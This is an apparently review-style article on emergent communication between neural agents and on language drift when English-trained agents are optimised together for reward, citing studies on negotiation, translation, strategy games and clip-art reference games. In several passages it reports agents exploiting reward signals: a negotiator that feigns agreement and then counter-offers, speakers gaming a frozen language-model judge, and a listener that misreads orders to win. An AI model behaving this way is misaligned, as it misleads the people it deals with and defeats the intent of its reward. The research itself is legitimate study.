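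Freezing a listener makes little sense at the start of a game without language, because the speaker can't learn anything useful from a network with random weights. Rita and colleagues instead varied how much the listener learns between speaker updates.

### Six attributes and a million objects

Each object in their experiment has six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million possible objects. The networks train on only 4,000 of them, with another 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Messages can have up to ten symbols from an alphabet of ten, so there are far more possible messages than objects. The speaker learns from rewards, and the listener learns from labelled examples. The researchers ran each condition six times, and nearly all runs ended with more than 99% reconstruction accuracy on the training objects.

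Very different codes can reach that score. The speaker could give each of the 4,000 objects an arbitrary string, which the listener memorises, or it could use the first symbol for the first attribute, the second symbol for the second, and so on. Each attribute value occurs in about 400 training objects, so a listener could learn the second code and then interpret messages about objects outside the training set, whereas with the arbitrary code it could only guess.

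Calculating the ideal reading directly would require summing over every possible object, so the researchers approximate it with the probe listener after the probe has learned the finished speaker's code. The probe's loss estimates the information loss, and subtracting it from the original listener's loss gives the co-adaptation loss. The probe learns from the 4,000 training objects for the training figures and from the full range of objects for the test figures. If the probe falls short of the ideal reading, the information loss looks too large and the co-adaptation loss too small by the same amount.

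When both networks learned continuously, as is usual, the information loss quickly fell to almost zero on both training and test objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but diverged on the test objects, so the pair had overfitted in this part of the loss. The speaker produced distinct messages even for objects it had never seen, but the listener got worse at interpreting them as it got better at interpreting messages about the training objects.

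### Listeners that start again after every update

The study compares three ways of training the listener. The *continuous listener* learns alongside the speaker throughout. For the *partial listener*, the researchers replace the listener after every speaker update with a new one that has random weights, and train it for a set number of steps. The *early-stopping listener* also starts anew each time, but it trains until its performance on the validation objects stops improving. Restarting is one of several ways to disrupt what a listener has learned, and it takes a lot of computation because every speaker update requires a new listener.

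Each resulting code receives two scores, one for *generalisation* and one for *compositionality*. To measure generalisation, a fresh listener learns the code from the training objects, with early stopping, and reconstructs test objects from the speaker's messages. The score is the average share of attributes it gets right, and guessing would give about 0.10. The original listener takes no part, so a low score reflects the code rather than that listener's memorisation. Compositionality is the rank correlation between how much two objects differ and how many edits separate their messages.

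The researchers also tried simpler changes to the continuous listener, all standard ways to limit overfitting: dropout, which switches off random units during training; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and removing layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network.

| Listener during the speaker's training | Generalisation | Compositionality | Co-adaptation loss on test objects |
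|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Continuous, no layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| Continuous, weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Continuous, weight decay and no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Partial, best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The gap between 0.58 and 0.95 is large, and the speaker, task and learning signal are the same in both conditions. When the information loss is near zero, a co-adaptation loss of 4.64 corresponds by the formula to a typical probability of about 1% on the right test object, and a loss of 1.10 to about a third. The two measures don't always change together. Dropout, weight decay or removing layer normalisation alone raised generalisation by 6 to 14 points but left the test loss within its normal variation between runs.

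The partial listener restarted from random weights after every speaker update, so it had no shared history with the speaker, but overtraining it still led the speaker to a poor code. With fewer than about 50 training steps per update, the listener learned too little, and the pair did badly even on training objects. Between 50 and 250 steps, results on training and test objects were both close to their best. Beyond 250 steps, training performance was perfect, but generalisation fell sharply to roughly the level of the continuous listener.

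This complicates the co-adaptation explanation, because a restarted listener, unlike a frozen one, still adapts to the current speaker each time. The outcome depended on whether the listener learned a way of reading messages that extends beyond the training objects or memorised the messages for those objects. Plausibly, once a listener has memorised 4,000 strings, the speaker earns as much reward for an irregular string as for a regular one, so training does not favour the regular one.

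Regularising the speaker had much less effect. Weight decay on the speaker alone raised generalisation only from 0.58 to 0.62 and left compositionality at 0.22. Combining it with the best-regularised listener gave a generalisation score of 0.82 instead of 0.87, a difference within the spread between runs. Rita and colleagues conclude that the listener is the main source of the overfitting. They tried fewer treatments on the speaker than on the listener. Speaker dropout did worse than weight decay, and removing the speaker's layer normalisation made training slow and unstable.

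They then repeated the comparison in a referential game with photographs, where the listener picks the target from 1,000 candidates. The photographs came from CelebA, a set of celebrities' faces, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the full training sets, the early-stopping listener improved generalisation only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.97 on CelebA and from 0.96 to 0.98 on ImageNet. With a hundredth of the data, it raised the score from 0.39 to 0.69 on CelebA (2,123 faces) and from 0.51 to 0.64 on ImageNet (12,683 images). The effect therefore extends beyond artificial objects, but it depends on scarce data. The compositionality scores showed no trend with photographs. On the smallest CelebA set, for example, they were 0.32 with the continuous listener and 0.30 with early stopping. The researchers suspect that the measure misses whatever structure these messages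 have.

### Adapting to a listener is also useful

If the co-adaptation term is the part that overfits, one might expect a speaker to do better without it. The researchers tested this by changing the weights of the two terms in the speaker's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le \tfrac12.$$

At $\alpha = ½$ the terms count equally, as in the ordinary game. At $\alpha = 0$ the speaker has to make its messages unambiguous but gets no reward for suiting the listener, although the listener still adapts to it. Generalisation was about 15 points lower at $\alpha = 0$ than at $\alpha = ½$.

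Any unambiguous code satisfies the information term, however irregular it is. But a listener that is still learning interprets a new message correctly only if it resembles messages the listener already interprets correctly, so the speaker gets a higher reward for messages that are easy to learn. Rita and colleagues note that this pressure fades as the listener approaches the ideal interpretation. Together with the step counts above, this suggests that a speaker benefits from adapting to a listener that generalises, but gains little from adapting to one that has memorised its messages.

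Putting too much weight on the listener also fails. Training quickly became unstable when the researchers tried values well above ½. Their main hypothesis is that a new listener's guesses are almost uniform, so a speaker that tries mainly to match them has an incentive to be fully ambiguous and never starts to build a code.

In their game the information loss nearly vanished without help, but this doesn't always happen. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), the speaker sees a few worked examples of a rule for transforming a grid of coloured cells and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The listener sees only the symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule. When the speaker learned from reward alone and was trained on all types of rule from the start, it sent almost the same message for every rule, and the pair solved only 2.3% of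 new three-step rules. Adding a loss term that favours messages varying with what the speaker sees raised this to 15.0%, and teaching the one-step rules first gave 15.8%.

Capone then trained new listeners on the messages of frozen speakers. These listeners solved 11 to 12% of the new rules from the informative codes and at most 3% from the failing ones. The exceptions were some failing codes whose speakers' choice of symbols had been kept more random by training. A better listener can't recover information that the messages lack. The same collapse appeared in a small pilot with two copies of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The added term prevented it in seven of the eight versions evaluated.

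Because the listener kept learning in every condition, the experiment also separates the effect of the speaker's learning signal from the effect of the listener's learning. Speakers that received the listener's error gradient did not collapse in any training order, and the pairs solved about 19% of the new rules. Their messages also carried more information about the rule. A simple decoder identified the right family of rules, out of 239, for 42% of the gradient-trained speaker's messages, compared with 9% of the reward-trained speaker's. New listeners also learned the gradient-trained code somewhat better than the reward-trained one, reaching 15%.

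### New objects are not new partners

Rita and colleagues' generalisation score measures how well a code works for objects it has not yet been used to describe. It doesn't measure distance from English, because neither network has learned any English. A code that scores 0.95 is presumably as opaque to an English speaker as one that scores 0.58. The difference is that a newcomer could learn to use the higher-scoring code by studying 4,000 examples.

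Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, gives separate names to the ability to generalise to new inputs and the ability to communicate with agents that trained elsewhere. The second relates more closely to the definition of a private code, and recent experiments have tested it directly in pairs and groups that learn together.

Joint training is still the usual arrangement. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), a speaker and a listener first learn colour words separately from labelled examples and then learn together from reward. Both sides also learn in the 2026 studies, although some use groups of agents instead of a single pair. One reason for training in populations, according to *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), is to avoid the "extreme co-adaptation" common in single pairs.

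In the foraging game in *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), two agents on a small grid each see the value of one item, send each other one of four symbols at every step, and have to pick up the more valuable item together. Each agent learns only from its own experience and reward. Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of games. When the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%, because each had learned to produce one code and read another and so could not understand its own messages. Adding a third agent, or letting agents also play with their own copies during training, raised success with a copy to between 94% and 97%.

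Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, swapped listeners between two jointly trained systems. In one system, the speaker heard sounds and had learned to describe them to a listener that saw pictures. When this speaker was paired with the other system's listener, which also heard sounds, accuracy was 9.2%, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 53.3% after two passes of further training with the new listener and to 84.2% after 100, while accuracy with the original listener fell from 82.5% to 71.2%. The initial failure may have more than one cause, because the new listener had trained with a different speaker and on a different sense. But the decline with the original listener shows that the speaker changed its messages to suit the new one.

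Agents that have never trained together can sometimes understand each other without retraining. Kim had speakers draw sketches from straight lines instead of sending symbols, and stopped training once agents within a group understood 95% of one another's sketches of handwritten digits. When each group was a single agent that had trained with itself, listeners from other groups picked the correct image out of ten 22.9% of the time, where chance is 10%. With 256 agents per group, they did so 89.8% of the time. Accuracy improved far less when groups had many speakers but few listeners, or the reverse. The larger groups also drew sketches that looked more like their targets, and listeners from other groups can rely on this resemblance, which arbitrary symbols lack. The sketches still looked highly abstract to humans.

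### Translating an invented code

If a code carries information, someone may be able to translate it after training. The earliest methods needed messages paired with English sentences about the same scene. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used no such pairs. They trained a speaker and a listener jointly on a referential game with photographs and collected the messages, each made of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. They then gave a translation system the messages and a separate set of ordinary English captions, without indicating which caption belonged to which message. They first trained the system on English, then adapted it to the messages, and then trained it to translate back and forth between the two.

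The system's translations scored between 6.08 and 9.21 on BLEU, the measure of overlap with human captions, depending on how the researchers chose the distractors. Translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.071, so the system was not just producing likely captions at random. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had far fewer to learn from. The translations often named the main object or theme correctly but missed the details, and some added things that weren't in the picture, such as a computer mouse.

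A second measure, the CLIP score, uses a separate model to measure how well a text fits an image. Real captions scored 0.29, the best translations 0.19, and translations of the untrained agents' meaningless messages 0.15. The best translations therefore closed less than a third of the gap between those meaningless messages and real captions. Part of the translations' fluency comes from the translator, which has learned what captions usually sound like, so a fluent translation is weak evidence that the original message resembled English.

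The content of a code can also be hard to translate. When all the pictures showed the same kind of object, such as giraffes, the pair still found the target among ten candidates about 70% of the time. Levy and colleagues suspect that the pair relied on features like camera angle, background and object size, which a caption writer might never mention. When training began from different starting weights, the resulting codes' translation scores on the same test pictures were uncorrelated, which the researchers take as a sign that every run creates its own code.

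*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) introduces an algorithm that searches invented messages for recurring pieces with stable meanings, like the "un" and "able" in English words. The algorithm can be checked on human languages and on artificial ones with known answers, but an invented code has no dictionary to check the results against. For translation, Levy and colleagues suggest a test that needs no dictionary: translate a message into English and back, then see whether the original listener still picks the right picture. They leave this test to future work.

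## Experiments in which two English-speaking agents are trained together

Networks that start from random weights know no English, so they cannot drift away from it. To study this drift, researchers first train two agents on human examples and then train them together for a reward that ignores wording. Between 2017 and 2023 they did this with negotiation, translation and a strategy game. These studies contain some of the most precise measurements of language drift, but the listener usually kept learning throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the drift depended on the listener's learning.

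### Negotiators with a fixed partner

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each agent is given its own point values for the items, totalling 10, and doesn't see its partner's. The agents take turns writing messages until one signals a deal. Each then separately outputs the agreed division, and both score 0 if the outputs conflict. The researchers collected 5,808 such dialogues between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network compromised too readily, so they trained it further with REINFORCE, using the points it won as the reward.

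Its partner in this second stage was another imitator, whose weights Lewis and colleagues fixed because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". They report this as an observation, without figures or transcripts from the joint run. As a second precaution, they made one update on human dialogues after every four updates from reward.

The resulting agent stayed close to human usage. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly it predicts each word, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues say the rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. Because they used both precautions at once, the result doesn't show which one preserved the language.

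Reward training against the fixed imitator raised the agent's average score against it from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but lowered the agent's score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. People reached a deal with the agent in 67.3% of negotiations, down from 76.5%. The agent tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitator than on people, who often walked away.

A version that also planned ahead, by simulating how the conversation might continue, sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and partners rarely reply with further bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned this pattern and so predicted that the opening would make its offer more likely to be accepted. Human partners found it frustrating. This looks like pragmatic drift, because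 the sentences are ordinary English but the agent's strategy depends on a reaction that people don't give. However, negotiation is partly a contest, and an agent can score higher against a partner who concedes easily even if other partners understand it just as well, so the difference between 7.1 and 4.3 doesn't measure a private code.

The study became famous when news outlets falsely claimed on 31 July 2017 that Facebook, where the researchers worked, had shut down its chatbots because they had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) dismissed the alarm the next day. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, reports a clarification from co-author Dhruv Batra that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots to use English, not shut them down. The paper had already described the fixed partner in June.

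### From French to German by way of English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures drift directly in the translation game, which goes from French through English to German. Both agents first learned to translate by training on transcripts of TED talks. They then played the game on Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 pictures with captions in several languages. They trained only on the French and German captions, and the researchers kept the English ones to score the speaker's messages.

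Write $m$ for the English message, $g$ for the correct German caption and $p_L$ for the listener's probabilities. The listener learns from labelled examples to raise $\log p_L(g \mid m)$, and the speaker learns by REINFORCE with the same quantity as its reward:

$$R = \log p_L(g \mid m).$$

The value of $R$ does not depend on whether $m$ is English. Lee and colleagues also had to cap message length because the speaker tended to repeat the same token.

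After joint training, the German translations improved from 16.30 to 24.51 BLEU, while the English messages fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, one speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The listener turned this into a grammatical German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. It got the jacket wrong but recovered the man, even though the message has no word for him.

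In one trained model, "punk" came to mean "child". The speaker used it for 15 of the 35 development captions whose English version contains "child". No training data associated the two words, so the agents must have acquired this meaning while playing. The listener translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into exactly the reference German for a child sitting on a rock.

These messages show both structural and semantic drift. The speaker lost grammatical words more often than nouns. When Lee and colleagues tested it on TED sentences, it produced "to" in 22% of the cases where the human translation had it, and the right noun in 38%. They suggest that the speaker's grammar can get worse as long as the listener still gets the content.

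The study has no held-out listener, so it doesn't show how much of the content a person, or the listener as it was before the game, could still recover.

The speaker's learning signal seems to make little difference to this result. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used the same game but trained the speaker with Gumbel-Softmax, which gave it the listener's error gradient. Without countermeasures, the English score fell by 14.9 points, from 29.4 to 14.5, compared with 14.8 points for Lee and colleagues' reward-trained speaker. Lu and colleagues attribute drift to co-adaptation and overspecialisation.

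Joint training doesn't always erode a language. In a smaller game with an artificial language, Lu and colleagues started both agents at about 65% correct usage, and plain joint training raised that figure on new objects. The two-word model would predict this for a pair that starts on the right side of the border, but not the decline in the translation game, where both agents also began with decent English.

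### How much of the gain came from the listener

Lee and colleagues included a baseline that kept the speaker fixed and trained only the listener. It scored 22.37 on German, 6.07 points above the starting value. Joint training gained 8.21 points, so the listener's learning alone accounts for about 74% of that gain. Training the speaker too added the other 2.14 points but lowered the English score by 14.80 points.

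The 74% does not measure co-adaptation, because the speaker's behavior never changed in the baseline. Much of what the listener learned there was probably how to translate picture captions, since it had previously been trained only on talks. The remaining 2.14 points are also uncertain, because the joint result had a standard deviation of 1.48 across three runs.

Two replications by Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues allow the same calculation. *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, a 2022 workshop paper, used recurrent networks, as Lee and colleagues had. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) used Transformers, the architecture of current language models. The table gives English BLEU first and German BLEU second. The replications calculated BLEU differently from Lee and colleagues, so only scores within the same column can be safely compared.

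| Which agent learns during the game | 2019, recurrent networks | 2022, recurrent networks | 2023, Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.18 / 16.30 | 32.6 / 18.0 | 36.2 / 23.8 |
| Listener only | 27.18 / 22.37 | 32.6 / 25.1 | 36.3 / 30.8 |
| Both | 12.38 / 24.51 | 30.0 / 30.3 | 29.6 / 33.2 |
| Speaker only | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The listener's learning alone accounts for about 58% of the gain in 2022 and 74% in 2023. The loss of English from letting the speaker learn varies much more. For each extra point of German, the pair lost about 6.9 points of English in 2019, 2.8 in 2023 and 0.5 in 2022.

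Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overstated the problem. They suspect that earlier runs went on too long, since German levels off and further training only damages the English. They chose learning rates so that their own methods peaked near the end of training. Their agents also started from better translations, and they changed the baseline used in REINFORCE and how they prepared the text, so they can't be sure which difference mattered. The Transformer runs support the idea that training length matters. English improved at first in every condition where the speaker learned, probably because the speaker was adjusting from talks to captions, and declined only later.

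The bottom row of the table would best distinguish co-adaptation from exploitation. English should stay intact there if co-adaptation is the main cause of drift, and deteriorate if exploitation is.

With a frozen listener, the speaker could use "punk" to mean "child" only if the listener already happened to read it that way. But the speaker would still have a reason to repeat "table" six times if repetition made the frozen listener more confident of the German word for table.

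A different task in the 2023 study comes closer to that condition. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete film reviews, with a reward from a fixed classifier that scored how positive the text was. The score rose from 0.489 to 0.596, while the model's perplexity on real reviews rose from 32.45 to 33.45, even with a penalty against drift. So a speaker can move away from its original language even when the model scoring it doesn't learn. But this classifier only has to recognise a positive tone, not recover a message. The researchers state that such effects get worse when the reward model also learns, but they don't test this with a learning classifier.

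### Rewards for staying in English

Lee and colleagues tried to restore English by adding judges to the speaker's reward. The first was a language model trained on ordinary English text, which scores how plausible a message is:

$$R_{\text{LM}} = \log p_L(g \mid m) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(m).$$

The second was a model trained to match pictures with captions. It scores how well the message fits the picture that the caption describes:

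$$R_{\text{image}} = \log p_L(g \mid m) + \beta_{\text{image}} \log p_{\text{image}}(\text{picture} \mid m).$$

The weights $\beta$ set how much each judge counts. Lee and colleagues also combined the two judges and tried language models trained on different texts.

| Judges added to the speaker's reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Picture matching | 14.20 | 26.23 |
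| Language model trained on Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, with picture matching | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Language model trained on picture captions (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| The same, with picture matching | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With both judges and a language model trained on captions, the speaker recovered nearly all of its original English score. The German score was also more than 3 points higher than under unconstrained joint training, so abandoning English did not improve performance in this game. This may be because the listener had already learned English and had less to relearn when the speaker kept to it.

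Both judges are frozen, and the picture matcher is in effect a frozen listener in a referential game. On its own, it raised the English BLEU score by only 1.8 points, about the size of the variation between runs, while the translation listener kept adapting. But BLEU measures wording, so the messages may have become more faithful to the pictures without a matching rise in the score.

The language model alone left loopholes. Speakers trained with it but without picture matching overused quotation marks, which are common in the texts that language models learn from but rare in captions. For the old man in the black jacket, one speaker wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table" and added stray quotation marks. The jacket's colour was missing from both the message and the German translation. When the researchers added picture matching, the speaker wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking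 on the table".

The language model can't detect such an omission because it never sees the picture. Speakers trained with the language model alone scored slightly better on plausibility than speakers trained with both judges, but their messages were further from the human captions. This is a mild case of speakers exploiting a frozen judge.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

The standard protection against drift in today's language models is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\pi_\theta$ is the speaker and $\pi_0$ a reference model, the penalised reward is

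$$R = r(x, m) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(m \mid x)}{\pi_0(m \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for message $m$ given input $x$. The speaker loses reward when it sends messages that it now finds much more probable than the reference model does. Usually the reference is the speaker as it was before reward training.

In the 2023 translation game, Noukhovitch and colleagues instead used a separate language model trained on English TED transcripts as the reference. It doesn't see the French sentence, so $\pi_0(m \mid x)$ becomes $p_{\text{LM}}(m)$. On average, the penalty term then equals

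$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\text{LM}}(m)\right] + \beta\, H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the speaker's messages. In other words, it is Lee and colleagues' language-model reward plus a bonus for variety, and it has the same blind spot for meaning. It helped little: English ended at 30.8 BLEU, compared with 29.6 without it and 36.2 at the start. German stayed at 33.2.

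The 2022 study used a reference that does see the French. It was a running average of the speaker's own recent weights, updated at every step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ are the speaker's current weights, $\bar\theta$ are the averaged weights, and $\eta$ sets how slowly the average follows the current weights. The penalty discourages sudden changes in how the speaker translates a given sentence, but the speaker can still move away from its starting point because the average can drift too. Even so, the English score ended where it began, at 32.6, and the German score reached 29.8, just below the 30.3 from unconstrained joint training.

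Elastic Reset, the method of the 2023 study, periodically replaces the speaker with its running average and then resets the average to the original speaker. With two resets in 50,000 updates, the final scores were 36.3 for English and 32.9 for German. Continuing to train the speaker on human French-to-English translations also preserved its English (35.2), but German reached only 32.2.

The listener kept learning in all of these runs, so joint training allows the speaker's language to drift but doesn't force it to. Whether the language drifts depends on what else constrains it.

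A listener may not have to forget English to learn its speaker's altered version. Noukhovitch and colleagues gave the trained listeners English captions written by humans and measured the quality of their German translations. Listeners from unconstrained joint training did at least as well as the others, and better than those trained with a fixed speaker. They had apparently learned to read the speaker's altered English in addition to ordinary English. This co-adaptation is milder than in the two-word model, where a listener can learn the swapped code only by giving up the English one. But the speakers in the recurrent-network runs had drifted by only 2.6 points, and a listener whose partner writes "punk" for "child" might lose more of its English.

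### Orders in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues tested their idea of protecting a listener by giving it several tasks. They used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. The speaker sees the state of the game and gives orders to the listener, which also sees the game and controls every unit. Both first learned from 76,045 human orders and the actions people took in response. They then trained together against simple programmed opponents, learning from wins and losses.

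The speaker could choose only from the 500 orders that people had used most often, so any drift had to be in what the orders meant, not in their structure.

Before reward training, the pair won 30.3% of games. Joint training raised this to 65.7%. When the researchers then paired the trained listener with the original speaker, which had learned only by imitating people, the win rate was 48.4%. The 17.3-point drop may reflect a private code, but it may also have arisen because the original speaker chooses worse strategies. The 48.4% win rate is still well above the 30.3% that the same speaker achieved with the listener before reward training, so the training had made the listener better at winning under human-style orders.

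A fairer comparison keeps the speaker the same and changes how the listener was trained. Jacob and colleagues trained another listener on three versions of the game at once, with a separate speaker for each. The versions differed in how much damage each type of unit does to the others, so each had a different best strategy.

| Listener's training | Games per version | Win rate with its own speaker | Win rate with the human-imitating speaker |
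|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three versions | 15,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| One version | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 45,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

At 15,000 games per version, the listener trained on three versions of the game did 12.3 points better with the human-imitating speaker than the listener trained on one, but it had also played three times as many games in total. When both listeners play 45,000 games, the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points (60.7% against 59.2%), so most of the apparent protection in this test could come from extra practice. On three further versions, with speakers that had trained separately, the advantage at equal total practice was between 2.4 and 4.2 points.

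The researchers also gave the listeners messages such as "build spearman" and recorded which units they built. For each type of unit named, they calculated how often the listener built every other type, and added up these error rates. A listener that always obeyed would score 0. The sum was 2.98 for the listener trained on one version and 1.98 for the one trained on three. The researchers give no figure for the listener before reward training, so some of these errors may have been there from the start.

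The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of other words, moving towards "spearman". Jacob and colleagues think this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules. A listener that builds a spearman when told to build a swordman wins a little more often, so reward training reinforces the mistake. When the rules vary, the same mistake helps in one version and hurts in another.

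This differs from the way "punk" came to mean "child". The reward in the translation game doesn't favour "punk" over any other word, and the new meaning works only because both agents use it. In MiniRTS, the listener can win more games by misreading "swordman" as an order for a better unit, even if the speaker never changes. Freezing the listener would prevent this kind of drift.

The experiment can't show whether the speaker would still misuse orders if the listener were frozen. For instance, the speaker might learn that the listener responds to one order with an unintended but useful action, and send that order whenever that action would help. Jacob and colleagues did use, as test partners, speakers trained by reward on other versions of the game. The label for these speakers, "RL-instr", suggests that only the speaker (the "instructor") learned, but the paper doesn't specify whether their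 training listener was fixed. It also doesn't report their win rates with that listener or any change in how they used the orders.

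## The same speakers with a joint or a fixed listener, judged by people

The translation and strategy-game experiments don't report the condition in which the listener is frozen and only the speaker learns. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of speaker with a frozen listener and the same four with a joint one, then had people play the listener's part. On average, people understood the speakers trained with a frozen listener slightly better, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The kind of speaker affected people's understanding much more than whether the listener was frozen.

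### The game and its speakers

The study uses Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 clip-art pictures showing the characters Mike and Jenny in scenes such as sitting by a fire or meeting a bear. Each picture has about six captions written by people. The speaker has to distinguish a target picture from one distractor. The researchers set aside 1,000 easy test pairs and 1,000 difficult ones, in which the two pictures are more alike.

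People first played both parts, with 50 rounds per condition. On difficult pairs, people who read a random human caption of the target chose the right picture 81% of the time. They chose correctly 97% of the time when the person sending the caption could see both pictures and pick the most useful caption. An accurate description is therefore not enough, and a speaker can do much better by learning what to mention.

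An "emergent" speaker starts with no language and learns from reward alone, using up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The other speakers are built around a captioning network that learns from human captions and takes only the target as input. They differ in which weights the reward can change.

In *reward fine-tuning*, REINFORCE adjusts the captioner's weights, with or without a KL penalty. In *multi-task learning*, the reward also changes those weights, while the captioner keeps learning from human captions. The two *rerankers* leave the captioner frozen. It proposes 20 captions, and a small extra network that sees both pictures learns from reward which caption to send.

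Write $s$ for a caption, $u$ for the two pictures, $u_t$ for the target picture and $t$ for its position. The *product-of-experts* reranker chooses captions with probability

$$\pi(s \mid u,t) \propto p(s \mid u,t)^{\lambda_f}\; p(s \mid u_t)^{\lambda_s}.$$

The first factor comes from the extra network, which merges the two pictures into one vector and learns which captions go with it. The second is the captioner's own probability for the caption. In the version the researchers trained with both listeners, $\lambda_s = 0$, so the captioner only supplies the candidates.

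The *noisy-channel* reranker uses

$$\pi(s \mid u,t) \propto p(t \mid s,u)\; p(s \mid u_t).$$

Here the extra network compares the caption with each picture separately and estimates how likely a listener is to choose the target. The speaker therefore contains its own model of a listener, which it learns from the real listener's choices.

### Two listeners that differ in more than one way

Both listeners turn the message and each picture into vectors, choose the picture whose vector best matches the message's, and return a reward of 1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong. The speakers learn from this reward by REINFORCE with either listener. This is a strength of the design, because the form of the learning signal stays the same when the listener changes.

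The joint listener learns during the game, while the fixed listener learned beforehand from distinctive human captions. The paper mentions no training on human captions for the joint listener before it met its speaker. Both listeners use ResNet-50, an image network that had learned from photographs. According to the appendix, the researchers kept this network frozen in the joint listener to limit drift, but tuned it while training the fixed listener, which should make that listener's vision better suited to clip art. The caption training and the tuning should both help the fixed listener, so any advantage it shows may overstate the benefit of freezing the listener. A cleaner test would train two identical listeners on human captions and then freeze one of them.

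### What people understood

The table shows how often people chose the target in difficult pairs. The intervals are estimates based on 400 human judgements per speaker. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ judgements, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

which comes to between 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points here.

| Speaker | Trained with joint listener | Trained with fixed listener | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
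|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | +0.06 | 0.00 to +0.12 |
| Multi-task learning | 0.71 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.09 to +0.03 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.81 | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.00 to +0.10 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.01 | −0.04 to +0.06 |

The paper reports 400 judgements for the speakers trained with a joint listener but doesn't repeat that number for the others. If the others received fewer, the intervals should be wider.

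Even with 400 in both groups, none of the four differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals for the two largest begin slightly below zero before rounding. The average gain from the fixed listener is 2.3 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 5.1. This is consistent with no benefit or a modest one, but makes a large average benefit unlikely in this game.

The intervals cover only chance variation in collecting judgements. The paper gives one figure per speaker and doesn't report the variation between training runs, which could easily be a few points. The researchers also retrained the variants that had scored highest in the joint condition. Those high scores were probably partly due to chance, so this choice slightly favours the joint listener.

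The evidence for differences between speakers is much stronger. With a joint listener, the noisy-channel reranker scored 17 points higher with people than reward fine-tuning did (interval about 11 to 23 points). The plain captioner, which never learned from reward, scored 0.78. Both speakers whose captioning weights were trained on reward scored lower than this with either listener, though for reward fine-tuning with the fixed listener the shortfall is within the margin of error. The noisy-channel reranker beat the captioner with both listeners, while the product-of-experts reranker clearly beat it only with the fixed one.

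In this experiment, freezing the part of the speaker that produces English helped people understand the messages more than freezing the listener did. A reranker can send only captions that the frozen captioner proposes, so its sentences remain fairly ordinary English however it learns to choose among them. For one picture, the noisy-channel reranker sent "jenny is wearing a funny hat". The plain captioner wrote that Mike was wearing the hat, when it was Jenny. Reward fine-tuning without a KL penalty produced "it is camping camping" and further repetitions, and multi-task learning produced "mike is jenny on the the tent".

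The emergent speaker, which had no such limit, reached 98% success with its joint listener, the highest of any speaker. It reached exactly 50% with people, who were guessing.

These results come from small recurrent networks and a single fixed listener, tested on one collection of clip-art pictures with two candidates at a time. A fixed listener trained on more captions could have helped its speakers more and misled them less.

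### The fixed listener as judge and as trainer

The researchers also used the fixed listener as a held-out judge of the speakers that had trained with joint listeners. Success with it predicted human success well and with statistical significance, while success with the joint listeners did not predict human success.

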